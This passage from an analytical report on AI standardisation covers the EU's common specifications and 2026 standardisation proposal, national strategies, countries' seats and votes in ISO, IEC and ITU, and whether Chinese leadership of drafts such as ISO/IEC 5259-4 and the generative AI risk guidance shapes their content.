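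Companies are less free to ignore a common specification than a harmonised standard, because a provider that does not follow a common specification has to show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

The Commission's power to write its own specification can also affect a committee when the Commission doesn't use it. Suppose the companies in a working group expect to pay 1 per sale under a loose standard, 3 under a stricter one and 5 under a Commission specification. If they insist on the loose text, the Commission will reject it and write its own with probability *q*. Insisting then costs them 1 + 4*q* on average, which is more than 3 only if *q* is above one half. The threat therefore works only if they think the Commission is more likely than not to act. Writing a good specification takes technical staff, and a company that doubts the Commission has enough of them will insist on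 the loose text.

The Commission wants to use common specifications more widely. KAN's *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives*, from a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standards work, explains that EU lawmakers had so far introduced them law by law. In May 2025 the Commission proposed, in its Omnibus IV package, to add them systematically to the EU's product laws. The proposal describes harmonised standards as a well-established tool and puts their number at more than 3,600 (Europaudvalget (2025)). The Commission therefore wants common specifications as a substitute where harmonised standards fail, and does not plan to replace the standards system.

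Critics fear that common specifications, the substitute for standards, will become a second system. Kommerskollegium's *Common Specifications*, a brief from Sweden's trade board, recommends using them only in well-defined exceptional cases and calls for clearer safeguards on transparency and legitimacy. The objection has some force because standards committees, though they may give companies too much influence, have rules on comments, objections and ballots, whereas the Commission could write a specification with much less outside scrutiny. A European Parliament summary of one of the bills describes common specifications as a last resort and says the Commission would have the power to write them only until the revised standardisation law enters into force.

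### The proposal of October 2026

The Commission proposed that revised law in early October 2026 to replace the 2012 regulation altogether. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, an analysis for the open-source group OpenForum Europe, Adach (2026) considers the old regulation largely successful but says that the legal status of harmonised standards had become uncertain, that the system adapted slowly to software, and that there was a dispute over access to the texts.

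The European Commission's proposal is mainly meant to speed up standards development. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the Commission expects the average development time for a standard to fall from six years to four. The proposal sets clearer deadlines for requested standards and treats common specifications as a "targeted fallback measure". Companies could use interim documents to help show compliance while a committee finishes the full standard. Bonini (2026), in *Norme tecniche per le imprese, la proposta di regolamento*, puts the expected savings for businesses at 300 million euros a year.

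Four years would still be slow for AI. The Commission gave CEN and CENELEC about two years, until the end of April 2025, to write the AI Act standards, so a four-year project would have finished about two years late. Interim documents could fill part of the gap. They would also make the first draft more valuable, because companies would start building their compliance systems around it and then resist changes.

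Under the proposal, the Commission could request standards from organisations other than CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, according to ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ's *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), a Greek analysis that closely follows Adach's. ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ welcomes this because organisations without official EU recognition develop many of the most important software standards. EUbusiness describes the change more narrowly, as a way for other organisations to contribute to technical work when a need is urgent or highly specialised.

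Either version is hard to reconcile with the worry about ETSI. American companies are prominent in many of the organisations that write software standards, some of which let companies vote directly. The Commission would gain expertise and speed, but could weaken the control that the 2022 law gave to European national bodies. The outcome will depend largely on the conditions the Commission attaches when it designates an organisation.

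Other parts of the proposal respond to complaints about openness. European and national standards bodies would have stronger duties to involve small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities. Anyone could read standards developed under EU law for free in dedicated repositories, which would write the recent court rulings into legislation. According to ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ, standards organisations would also have to publish a list of everyone who takes part in developing each standard. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) describes a request for more transparency made to the Commission in November.

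DIGITALEUROPE's *A European standardisation system fit for global influence* (2025), from a trade association for digital companies, argued that the main difficulties lay in how the old regulation worked in practice rather than in the law itself, and pointed to delays in citing standards in the Official Journal. The Commission is responsible for those citations, so deadlines for the standards bodies alone would not end the delays. In EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), SMEUnited, which represents small businesses, warns that the proposal could reduce small firms' role in standards to supporting EU legislation, when they also use standards to compete.

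The Commission gives competitiveness as its reason for the reform. The European Commission (2025) said the revision would reinforce the EU's influence in international standardisation. At a hearing reported in the EESC's *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (2026), an official called the revision a core element of the Competitiveness Compass, the Commission's economic programme. Stéphane Séjourné, the executive vice-president in charge, said in October that "those who set the standards shape the technologies, products and markets of tomorrow", an argument a Chinese official could also make. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must now examine the proposal and can still change it.

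### Britain, Japan, South Korea and India

Several other countries also have strategies. Britain set up an AI Standards Hub in 2022 to train people and help them find relevant projects. Japan adopted a new international standards strategy in June 2025, its first in 19 years, with AI among the priorities. South Korea hosted a summit on AI standards for ISO, IEC and ITU in December 2025. India hosted ITU's standards assembly in October 2024, where governments adopted its first resolution on AI standards. Hosting a meeting draws attention to a country but doesn't give it control over the text of a standard. The clearest example of influence among the four is still Japan's role in helping to lead the drafting of Regulation 157 on vehicles.

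### What the strategies ask for in content

Most of these goals concern who takes part in standards work, how fast it moves and who leads it, so a government could meet many of them with a standard that required almost nothing.

| | Goals for participation and process | Goals for content |
|---|---|---|
| China | A part in at least 20 international AI standards by 2026; adoption of over 85% of international standards | Standards on safety, industry and ethics; less algorithmic bias |
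| United States | Industry-led work; leadership in international bodies | Secure agents that can work together; approaches that promote innovation and reflect American values |
| European Union | Faster drafting; wider participation; more international influence | Standards that support the legal requirements of the AI Act |

The EU is the most specific about what standards should cover. Its request for AI standards lists ten subjects: risk management, the quality and governance of data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. The Commission wants ways to measure and declare accuracy but sets no minimum, which leaves JTC 21 to decide what level is "appropriate", a word the AI Act does not define.

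The American government has been clearer about what it wants to take out. In the 2025 Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI risk management framework. The framework is voluntary and not an international standard, but American experts often draw on it in standards committees, so removing a subject makes them less likely to propose a requirement on it.

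China's national standard for the security of generative AI services, which took effect in November 2025, sets numerical thresholds. A tester draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. Another laboratory could repeat the test. But the standard's list of unacceptable content includes violations of "core socialist values" alongside discrimination and breaches of privacy, so China would have to change the list before many other countries could vote for the standard as an international one.

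## Who holds the seats and the votes?

Some governments set targets for the seats they hold. The Japanese government, for example, wants to stay among the five countries with the most ISO and IEC secretariats until fiscal 2030, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *知的財産推進計画２０２６・国際標準部分抜粋（案）*, a draft of its 2026 plan for intellectual property and standards.

| | ISO P-memberships, Nov 2021 | ISO secretariats, end 2023 | ISO convenorships, end 2023 | IEC secretariats, 2024 | IEC chairs, Nov 2021 |
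|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 732 | 81 | 292 | 15 | about 10 |
| United States | 564 (in 2025) | 93 | 416 | 27 | 28 |
| Germany | 703 | 133 | 367 | 38 | 57 |
| Japan | 646 | 81 | 228 | 24 | 19 |
| France | 633 | 82 | 220 | 22 | 22 |
| Britain | 714 | 75 | 229 | 19 | 13 |

The figures for ISO secretariats and convenorships come from ISO's annual table (2024). The IEC secretariat figures are Barrett's, with the Japanese, French and British numbers calculated from his percentages. The 2021 figures come from *Participation in ISO* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. ISO's table leaves out committee chairs. ISO's technical management board announces chairs under the national body that nominated them, without giving their nationality or employer, as in JSA's *Resolutions Adopted by the Technical Management Board in 2026* (2026).

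China takes part in the most ISO committees, Germany runs the most committees in both organisations, and American experts convene the most ISO working groups. Together the six countries held about 70% of ISO's roughly 3,270 secretariats and convenorships at the end of 2023. China had 11%, while the United States and Germany had between 15% and 16% each. *China deepens standards cooperation* (Cheng, 2025) reports that by July 2025 Chinese experts were taking part in about 99% of ISO's committees and leading around 10%.

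In the IEC, the large countries take part in nearly every committee. In November 2021, Germany was a participating member (P-member) of 189 of the roughly 200 committees, China of 188 and Japan of 186.

Germany holds 171 secretariats across the two organisations, followed by the United States (120), Japan (105), France (104), China (96) and Britain (94). Only eleven secretariats separate third place from sixth, and committees on any subject count, so Japan could protect its rank by taking on committees nobody else wanted. All six countries also sit on ISO's technical management board, which allocates secretariats (July 2026 list in Ohde, 2026, *第96回 ISO/TMB（技術管理評議会）結果報告*).

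### How fast China rose

The fullest public study of the trend is Barrett's, which the United States Studies Centre in Sydney published in December 2024. He compiled the series from more than two decades of annual reports, archived copies of the ISO and IEC websites, newspaper articles and reports by national bodies. He counted each secretariat and each convenorship in ISO as one leadership position, but counted only secretariats in IEC.

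His main finding is that China increased its leadership positions "between five and 17 times". The upper figure comes from ISO, where China had 21 positions in 1998 and 373 in 2023. The lower figure does not match his IEC series, in which China went from 6 secretariats in 2012 to 15 in 2024, a factor of 2.5. Much of the 17-fold increase reflects how few ISO posts China held in 1998. Measured from 2012, its ISO positions tripled, which is still a steep rise.

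China's recent growth has come mostly from convening working groups. Its ISO secretariats rose from 6 in 2000 to 51 in 2012 and 79 in 2019, fell to 66 in 2020 and were back at 81 by the end of 2023. Gong and Zhang give 76 for 2022, though ISO's table for that year has 79. Between 2019 and 2023, China gained only two secretariats, while its convenorships rose from the 199 that ISO listed to 292. One likely reason is that new projects often bring new working groups, so a country that proposes many projects can gain convenorships without waiting for another country to give up a committee.

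Chinese officials report larger gains than ISO's tables show. According to SESEC's summary of their figures, China added 26 secretariats, 30 committee chairs and 486 working group convenors during the five-year plan that ended in 2025. ISO's tables show a net gain of 77 Chinese convenorships in the first three years of that plan. The Chinese figure probably counts every new appointment, including those to groups that have since closed, and covers organisations other than ISO.

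Other countries' positions changed too. Between 2000 and 2021, the number of ISO secretariats held by the United States fell from 139 to 98, while Japan's rose from 35 to 81 and South Korea's from none to 20. The mostly rich countries of the OECD still held 84% of ISO's leadership positions in 2023, down 13 percentage points from 1998, and more than 90% of IEC's secretariats. Non-OECD countries other than China had 4.5% of the positions in ISO and about 1% in IEC. India publishes the third-most science and engineering papers in the world but ran no IEC committees in 2024.

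Barrett compared these posts with each country's patents and scientific papers. European countries, above all Germany, hold more posts than their patents would predict, while China holds fewer than either its patents or its papers would predict. He concludes that China's rise mostly reflects its growth as an economy and a source of new technology. The comparison depends on the value of the patents, and he warns that Chinese subsidies may have inflated China's patent count. Even heavily discounting Chinese patents would not explain why European countries hold more posts than their own patents predict. Part of the reason must be that European countries set up many of these committees and a secretariat has no fixed term.

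ITU-T, the UN telecoms body, shows a much larger change. Chinese companies submitted 4% of the contributions to its standards in 2002 and 55% in 2021, according to a dataset that Barrett cites. In a study commissioned by NIST, participants said that dozens of low-quality proposals had swamped some groups. China nominated 11 experts as ITU-T chairs or vice-chairs for the 2025 to 2028 term, and Gong and Zhang report that all 11 won their posts.

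### Who runs SC 42

SC 42 has more than 30 P-members and more than 20 O-members, and ISO's website lists the current members. More than 80 other committees and organisations have liaison status, which lets them contribute without a vote.

The United States holds the secretariat of SC 42. ANSI delegates most of its ISO secretariats to other American organisations with expertise in the relevant industry, but its own employee Heather Benko has managed SC 42 since the committee began. ANSI also runs the parent committee, JTC 1, whose next chair, Laura Lindsay, works for Microsoft, according to ANSI (2025).

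JTC 1 appointed Wael William Diab, an American, as SC 42's first chair in 2017, and he still held the post in November 2024. Chairs can serve at most nine years, so he must hand over by about 2027, and ANSI will nominate his successor. Analysts of Chinese technology policy reported in 2018 that Diab was then a senior director at Huawei. The list of SC 42 officers published by ISO/IEC JTC 1 gives only each person's national body, so it cannot confirm this or show who has employed him since. If the reports are right, a table of officers by country would have counted the post as American while a Chinese company paid the chair's salary. That would fit a pattern Barrett describes, in which Chinese companies such as Huawei began by hiring experienced Westerners to represent them in standards bodies.

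The same list gives the convenors as of November 2024:

| Group | Subject | Convenor | National body from |
|---|---|---|---|
| WG 1 | Foundational standards | Paul Cotton | Canada |
| WG 2 | Data | David Boyd | United States |
| WG 3 | Trustworthiness | David Filip | Ireland |
| WG 4 | Use cases and applications | Fumihiro Maruyama | Japan |
| WG 5 | Computational approaches | Ning Sun | China |
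| JWG 2 | Testing, with the software engineering committee | Adam Smith; Stuart Reid | Britain (both) |
| JWG 3 | Health | Shusaku Tsumoto | Japan |
| JWG 4 | Functional safety, with an IEC committee | Riccardo Mariani | Italy |
| JWG 5 | Language processing, with the language and terminology committee | Lauriane Aufrant; Avashlin Moodley | France; South Africa |
| JWG 6 | Conformity assessment | Martina Paul; Graeme Drake | Switzerland; Australia |

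Groups marked JWG are joint working groups. Where the table lists two names, the second person represents the partner committee. A convenor is usually a national of the country whose national body is in the last column.

Of the ten convenors that SC 42 itself supplies, five came from European national bodies, two from Japan's, and one each from the Canadian, Chinese and US bodies. The Chinese convenor's group deals with computing methods, which matter less to regulators than risk management or testing. SC 42 assigned ISO/IEC 42001, the standard that companies can be certified against, to the Canadian convenor's group.

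Project editors, who maintain the text, were even more European in the committee's early years. In October 2020 SC 42 reappointed editors for eleven documents. British experts had four, German and French experts two each, and experts from China, India and Japan one each. None came from the United States, which held the chair and the secretariat.

Convenorships tend to stay with the same national body. When the convenors of SC 42's data and computing working groups stepped down, each was succeeded by someone from the same national body, and the computing group's new convenor had been its secretary. Where a group's leadership has stayed in one country, researchers cannot compare SC 42's drafts from before and after a move.

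### What a table of seats leaves out

In February 2025 ISO's technical management board set up a committee on customer contact centres and gave China the secretariat, according to a resolution in a collection published by JSA. In ISO's annual table, this committee counts as much as SC 42, the AI subcommittee. SESEC tried to account for subject matter by selecting 100 ISO committees that deal with digital technology. In November 2021 China was a member of all of them but ran only seven, while the United States ran 24, Germany 16 and Japan 14. China held no subcommittee secretariats in JTC 1. The American lead over China was proportionally much larger on this measure than in the overall count, where the United States had 98 secretariats to China's 68.

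P-membership shows even less about how much work a country does, because one country may send a single delegate to a committee and another may send five. Iran added 149 ISO participations between 2017 and 2024, more than any other country, and Barrett could not find out why. IEC's 229 committees had 23,333 experts in 2025 (IEC, 2026), about 100 per committee, and the tables of posts cover only a few of them.

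A large delegation doesn't bring more votes. When JTC 1 met in Chengdu in November 2025, 29 of the more than 100 delegates were Chinese, according to SESEC's *China Hosted Second Plenary Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1 in 2025*. Hosting makes it easier to send many delegates. The delegation got the committee to set up a group on neuromorphic computing, which uses chips modelled on the brain. But in a ballot each of the 49 participating countries would have had one vote, so China's would have counted the same as Ireland's.

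Claims about how many standards a country has "led" are harder to interpret than counts of seats. The official Chinese summary that SESEC reported gives two figures for the international standards China led under the latest five-year plan, 1,079 and 532. Li (2026), in *2025年我国标准国际化工作成效显著*, counts proposals and published standards separately, reporting that China submitted 1,740 proposals to ISO and IEC over the five years and led 1,183 published standards. For 2025 alone, the figures are 505 and 285. Gong and Zhang give 1,337 as both the number of proposals China had submitted and the number of standards Chinese experts had led.

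Published standards are a better measure than proposals, because a proposal may fail or lapse. IEC issued 824 publications in 2025. If ISO issued about as many documents that year as the 1,465 it published in 2023, China led roughly one in eight of the two bodies' publications, close to its share of ISO's posts.

Sorting people by country also hides their employers. A multinational's staff can represent several countries, including China. In June 2025, 3,333 representatives of foreign-invested companies were members of China's national standards committees, 5.4% of the total, according to SESEC's *Participation Statistics of Foreign Invested Enterprises in China’s National Standardization Committees*. An American company with a Chinese subsidiary may therefore help shape both the American and the Chinese position on the same draft. But these representatives are a small share of the members,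 and the Chinese state runs the body that casts China's vote.

Europe's votes could matter more than any country's secretariats. CEN has 34 member countries, and ISO had 127 full members at the end of 2023. If all 34 opposed a draft and every other full member supported it, 27% of the votes would be negative and the draft would fail. Many countries never vote, so a smaller group would usually be enough to block a draft. In a ballot with 71 yes and no votes, as in the final vote on Microsoft's document format, 18 European countries could have stopped the draft. They could not have passed a draft that the P-members from other continents opposed.

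European countries may not vote together. CEN lets them coordinate, and they have a common interest in international standards that suit EU law, but each votes separately in ISO. In 2009 the Czech and Swiss bodies offered experts for China's second attempt to standardise WAPI, its rival to Wi-Fi security. China has potential partners too. According to SESEC, it has signed 65 documents on standards cooperation with 48 countries in its Belt and Road programme. No public evidence shows whether these agreements lead the countries to vote with China more often.

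### What full ballot records could show

ISO publishes how many committees each member takes part in, and each committee's web page lists its members. Committee members can see how each country voted and what it commented, but outsiders normally cannot. Outsiders also cannot look up which country made which proposal. NIST was already asking for better information in a 1986 report cited by Barrett.

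The secrecy protects any confidential company information in the comments, and experts can change their minds more easily when their government or employer isn't watching every exchange. These reasons apply more to working group discussions than to a country's final yes or no vote.

With full records, a researcher could look for voting blocs, but would have to allow for how easily most drafts pass. Suppose France and Germany each vote yes on 90% of drafts. If they decided independently, both would vote yes on 81% of drafts and no on 1%, so they would agree 82% of the time by chance. Agreement on 84% would therefore mean very little, and while 98% would be striking, it could still come from two countries with similar industries disliking the same clauses. The researcher would need to compare them with a country like Canada or Japan, which has similar industries but no part in CEN, and to look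 mainly at close ballots.

The records could also be used to check whether a group of votes changed a result. For each draft, one could remove the European votes, or those of countries that joined in the three months before the ballot, and count again. For the contest over Microsoft's format, such a recount could only produce a range of guesses, because nobody had published how the eleven newcomers finally voted. If late joiners kept deciding ballots in favour of one company's proposals, that would be much stronger evidence of vote-gathering than a count of P-memberships.

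Votes come late in the process, however. A country that got everything it wanted in the working group votes yes, and so does one that lost every argument but prefers the standard to nothing. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need the successive drafts, the comments on them, and a record of which comments the committee accepted. ISO and IEC could release these a few years after each standard is published, when most of the commercial secrets in them would be out of date.

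## Does leading the drafting give a country the content it wants?

In November 2026 Chinese officials announced that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards. Of these, 29 are general, on subjects such as data governance, and 49 are for particular sectors, such as smart cities and manufacturing, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). The officials called the standards global public goods. People who distrust China's role might find the same number alarming, because they assume that whoever leads a text fills it with their own preferences. Whether either view is right depends on what the standards require, what other countries changed in them and who uses them, and the count covers none of these.

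### What "led" covers

Xinhua translates 牵头 as "led", but the Chinese word applies to a text at any stage. *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* (付, 2026) gives examples from the same press conference. Part 1 of a series on predictive maintenance, which uses AI to foresee when a machine will fail, has already been published. A standard on AI models for running cities, which involves experts from 16 countries, is only an approved project. The officials described a third text, on the risks of generative AI, as a proposal, although it had already reached the committee draft stage.

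The figure is also much larger than China's output in SC 42. SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) lists six published SC 42 texts that Chinese experts had led by December 2025, and five more in progress. Two of the six are full International Standards, two are Technical Specifications and two are Technical Reports, which contain no requirements. According to a Luxembourg data sheet, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), SC 42 had 44 published texts and 48 in development in July 2026, so Chinese experts had led roughly one in seven of the published texts. The 29 general standards must include work in other committees, many projects started in 2026, or both.

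China has plenty of people for this work. The market regulator counts nearly 400 Chinese experts in AI work at ISO and IEC, and 155 registrations in SC 42 alone, according to China National Radio (2026), in *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式人工智能治理国际标准提案*. (Someone who sits in two groups may count twice.)

CIRA's *A New "Great Game?"* (2022), a study for NIST by the research arm of an American defence contractor, found that Chinese policy documents heavily emphasise the number of posts held, proposals made and standards led. It concluded that it "remains mostly unknown" whether the standards themselves were designed to favour Chinese interests.

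### Facial recognition at the UN telecoms body

The best-known accusation against Chinese drafters concerns ITU-T. In December 2019, the Financial Times' *Chinese tech groups shaping UN facial recognition standards* reported, based on leaked documents, that Chinese companies were proposing standards there for facial recognition, video monitoring, and the surveillance of cities and vehicles. The companies included the equipment maker ZTE, the camera maker Dahua and the state-owned operator China Telecom.

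The proposed standards would let different companies' surveillance technology work together, according to Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* (2019). A city could then connect one manufacturer's cameras to another's face-matching software. The city would no longer depend on a single supplier, and following a person from one camera network to the next would be easier.

Engadget's *Chinese companies want to help shape global facial recognition standards* (2019) reported that human rights campaigners called the proposals a threat to civil liberties. Two months earlier, the US government had put Dahua on its export blacklist over the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Mehwish Ansari of the free-expression group Article 19 also objected to the process, saying in a quotation reproduced in *Chinese tech companies to shape UN standards on facial recognition* (2023) that ITU standards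 meetings had virtually no experts on human rights, consumer protection or data protection. Their near-absence matters because consensus can remove only what a participant opposes.

The leaks concerned proposals, so they do not show how much of the text other members later changed. There is also little evidence of use abroad. Experts told the Financial Times that developing countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia commonly adopt ITU standards as policy. Richard Wingfield of Global Partners Digital, which works on human rights online, said that African states tend to go along with China and the ITU because they lack the resources to write their own standards. These statements describe a general pattern and do not show that any particular country has adopted a facial recognition standard.

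Even if a country adopted an ITU standard, it would be hard to tell what difference the standard made. China had agreed to supply surveillance technology to many of the same countries under its Belt and Road programme, so Chinese cameras could have spread without any standard. Public tenders that cite the ITU text would be better evidence, especially if the requirement kept other manufacturers from bidding.

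The Financial Times also pointed out that Europe and North America have their own standards bodies, such as IEEE and 3GPP, which it described as dominated by domestic industry. On this view, Chinese companies took their proposals to the ITU partly because they had the most room to influence standards there.

### "New IP", the proposal that failed

In September 2019 Huawei, two Chinese mobile operators and China's industry ministry asked ITU-T to study a new design for the internet's basic protocol, called "New IP". Today's Internet Protocol sends data in packets but doesn't guarantee when they will arrive. The sponsors argued that remote surgery and holographic calls would need guaranteed arrival times, and that satellites and tiny sensors would need more flexible addresses.

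The Internet Engineering Task Force, the engineers' body that maintains the current protocol, replied in March 2020 that it saw no evidence that existing protocols could not evolve to meet these needs. It warned that a separate design could produce networks that could not communicate with each other. RIPE NCC, which allocates internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, also objected, as did several Western governments. Some critics feared that the design would help network operators, many of them state-owned, identify users and cut them off. Huawei denied that this was the purpose.

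In practice, ITU-T needs broad agreement to start work of this size, and the sponsors did not get it. The proposal had stalled by the end of 2020, though parts of it later came back under other names. Political distrust probably strengthened the opposition, but the proposal would have struggled anyway. As with WAPI, almost everyone already used the technology it was meant to replace, which another organisation maintained.

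Chinese companies made both the camera proposals and the New IP proposal, in the same UN body and the same year. One difference was who stood to lose. New IP threatened the work of network engineers and equipment makers, who follow standards meetings closely, while any harm from a surveillance standard would fall mainly on the people being filmed.

### ISO/IEC 5259-4 and its European adoption

Chinese officials point to ISO/IEC 5259-4, a 2024 standard on data quality for machine learning. 付 reports that Fan Kefeng, vice-president of the institute that runs China's mirror committee for SC 42, said in November 2026 that EU bodies had adopted the standard as an important technical reference for assessing AI compliance.

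Chinese experts led the project, but their group had an American convenor and its committee had an American secretariat. The standard describes how to plan, collect, prepare, label, check and discard data. The final draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), opens mostly with recommendations. Organisations "should" document their principles for data quality, measure the data against targets and protect the health of the people who label it. Good quality means that the data meet the organisation's own requirements. If one hospital supplier wants 99% of its X-ray images labelled correctly and another accepts 80%, both can follow this guidance by documenting their targets and checking the data against them.

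One possible sign of Chinese influence is the long clause on data labelling, which covers the tools, the division of tasks and the checking of results. The drafters justified it by citing a maturing market for labelling services. Zhu (2024) reports in *China's approach to AI standardisation* that China also has a national code of practice for labelling. Comparing the two texts would show whether the clause was based on the Chinese code. But the clause could have arisen without Chinese influence, because everyone who trains a model on labelled data needs such a process, and the EU's AI Act lists labelling among the practices that data governance must cover.

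European bodies adopted the standard. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) shows that the European committee JTC 21 voted in 2024 on adopting the whole 5259 series directly, so the vote did not single out the Chinese-led part. CEN approved Part 4 on 18 May 2025 "without any modification", according to the European edition, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). National bodies then had until November 2025 to adopt it. Germany's version is DIN EN ISO/IEC 5259-4.

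None of this gives the standard a presumption of conformity under the AI Act. For that, it would have to be listed in the Official Journal, as the European Commission restated in its request for AI standards. The foreword to the European edition of 5259-4 mentions neither such a request nor the AI Act. A company can still cite the standard when it explains its data practices to an authority, but the authority does not have to accept it as proof. Fan was right about the adoption, but the link to compliance is weaker than the statement suggests. "EU bodies" is also a loose description of CEN and CENELEC, which have members outside the EU.

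The standard also matches the law poorly. *Mapping Data Governance Requirements Between the European Union's AI Act and ISO/IEC*, a presentation by Aiyankovil, Hernandez and Lewis, split the Act's article on data into 22 requirements and compared them with at least 135 in the 5259 series. They initially found no direct matches. The two texts define different terms and go into different levels of detail. An earlier review by the Commission's research centre (JRC), *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan in support of the AI Act*, was more positive, finding that the international standards then under consideration partly covered the Act's requirements.

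### A European text on the same subject

JTC 21 is therefore writing its own data standard, prEN 18284. James Davenport of the University of Bath in England convenes the working group and presented an outline in June 2025 (Davenport 2025, in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*). The draft will contain requirements as well as guidance and define ways to measure whether data are representative, relevant, complete and correct, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*.

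| | ISO/IEC 5259-4 | prEN 18284 |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Chinese experts, under an American convenor | Convenor from a British university |
| Starting point | Data quality in any organisation | Article 10 of the AI Act |
| Content | Process guidance; the organisation sets its own targets | Requirements, guidance and quality measures |
| Status | Published in 2024, European standard since 2025 | Still in development in July 2026 |
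| Effect under the AI Act | No presumption of conformity | Presumption of conformity if the Official Journal lists it |

The European text reflects the preferences of its home jurisdiction far more openly than the Chinese-led one. Davenport's outline ties its section on dataset governance to a paragraph of the Act, and includes sections on removing bias from the raw data and the labels. This isn't a fair measure of the two groups' skill at steering the drafting, though, because only European national bodies vote in JTC 21 and the Commission had specified the subject in advance, while the Chinese experts had to satisfy an international committee.

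Even with those advantages, the European drafters did not standardise the paragraph of the Act that permits companies to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect bias. Davenport said this was partly because the paragraph grants a permission and sets no requirement, and partly because the members lacked the expertise to turn a phrase like "strictly necessary" into a standard. Davenport was also still asking for help with measures of bias.

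ISO/IEC 24029-2, an SC 42 standard on using formal methods to test neural networks, is a closer comparison. Its French editor, Arnault Ioualalen, heads Numalis, which sells tools for this kind of testing. As with data labelling, the choice of subject is the clearest link between the leader's interests and the text.

### The guidance on generative AI risks

SC 42's Chinese-led project on generative AI is more informative, because an early draft is public. China's national body, SAC, proposed it in April 2024 in *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence — Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), which named An Qing of Alibaba as project leader. When the ballot opened that October, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's ballot form of the same name (2024) listed SC 42 as a whole, rather than SAC, as the proposer. It gave ANSI's Heather Benko as the contact and kept An as project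 leader.

Chinese officials say they are writing the text with "multiple countries" but do not name them. A new project normally needs experts from five P-members, so China should have at least four partners. The working group's convenor comes from Ireland's national body.

The text will be a Technical Specification for organisations that develop or use generative AI. It will cover the objectives they should consider, the sources of risk, who should deal with each risk, and what controls to use. According to *ISO/IEC CD TS 25568*, a page from Serbia's standards institute (ISS), SC 42 had planned to circulate a committee draft in August 2025, but the consultation began only on 8 May 2026. After this delay of almost nine months, the planned publication date of January 2027 looks hard to meet.

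The drafters' initial outline, from June 2024, lists eight objectives, including human autonomy, privacy, fairness and the avoidance of catastrophic threats. Much of the vocabulary would be familiar to AI safety researchers in London or San Francisco. The drafters mention models that behave differently when observed, help with making chemical or biological weapons, and "value lock-in", the danger that AI makes the values of one period permanent.

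Under accuracy, the drafters wrote that generated content needs to "align with mainstream social values and objective laws". China's 2022 rules for recommendation algorithms similarly tell providers to promote mainstream values, and its national standard on generative AI lists violations of "core socialist values" first among the risks, as Zhu notes. A Chinese regulator could easily read the drafters' line as support for political censorship. But a few paragraphs later, under fairness, the same draft calls for content that fits "various preferences in society", which weakens that reading. The public version does not show who wrote either line, because an ad hoc group of SC 42 had worked on the outline.

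Another passage suits companies more than governments. The drafters argue that it is hard to deal with malicious users at the level of the model, and that the platform or service provider has to manage them. In their table of responsibilities, malicious use falls to AI providers and regulators. The developer of the underlying model does not appear in that row. Alibaba develops models, so it would benefit from this division, but so would OpenAI or Mistral. (Alibaba also sells AI services, so it would carry some of the burden too.)

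Much of the outline was still empty, and the sections on analysing risks, treating them and choosing controls had only headings. China's early lead therefore gave it influence over the structure and the list of objectives, but the most practical parts remained open to everyone in the group. Some of the wording could not have lasted anyway. In several places the drafters wrote that "generated knowledge shall fully consider" its own effects, which makes nobody responsible for considering them.

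### Does consensus remove national preferences?

Defenders of the committees say a text must lose its national features before enough countries will accept it. ISO/IEC 5259-4 fits this account, since almost everything in its opening clauses could have come from Canada or France. But China's first draft may have been just as neutral. Only the early drafts and the comments on them would show whether other countries removed anything.

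The Chinese-led ISO project on generative AI is better evidence that a country can lead the drafting without getting the content it wants. In December 2025, SC 42's Chinese mirror committee discussed a national standard on the same subject, proposed mainly by people from Alibaba Cloud who also contribute to the ISO text. According to SESEC, the proposers wanted to borrow the ISO framework, but one of them said its technical specifications were unlikely to apply directly in China. They expected to change so much that the national standard would not count as even a modified adoption of the ISO text.

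Other members may have objected to Chinese content, or the drafters may have left it out because they knew it would not pass. In both cases the need for consensus would have limited what China could get. Alternatively, the drafters may never have wanted Chinese rules in the ISO text and always planned a separate version for home. China did something similar with its standard on assessing how well companies manage AI risk. Its drafters took guidance from an SC 42 standard but added their own risk levels and a numerical method. The Europeans also adopted the 5259 series and kept writing prEN 18284. A government that needs precise rules for its own law will probably write them at home, whoever led the international text.

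Proposals led by countries other than China also meet objections in SC 42. In October 2024 Germany and the United Kingdom objected to a Korean-led proposal for a template to document the ethical implications of an AI application (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024). The committee sent it to a ballot anyway. Two countries' objections therefore don't always stop a project, even at the stage when it would be easiest to drop.

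Consensus is a weaker safeguard against preferences that the participants share. Most national bodies would resist a reference to "core socialist values", but they might accept a clause that moves responsibility away from model developers. Developers in several countries would welcome that clause, and the customers and members of the public who might object are less likely to have an expert in the group. A reader who looks only for Chinese influence will miss such a clause if it stays in the standard.

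Leading a project can also bring domestic benefits before the international standard is finished. At the December meeting, many Chinese experts wanted to publish the national standard on generative AI risks before the ISO version to gain a first-mover advantage. Alibaba Cloud's staff already knew the ISO framework and could reuse it before companies outside the working group could read it.

Committee drafts normally circulate only among members, so outsiders may have to wait for publication to learn whether "mainstream social values" stayed in the text. Researchers may also be able to compare drafts from SC 42's data group before and after its leadership moved to another country. According to SESEC, the group's convenor came from the American national body in November 2024, but a Chinese expert held the post by December 2025.

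## Who employs the experts who write AI standards?

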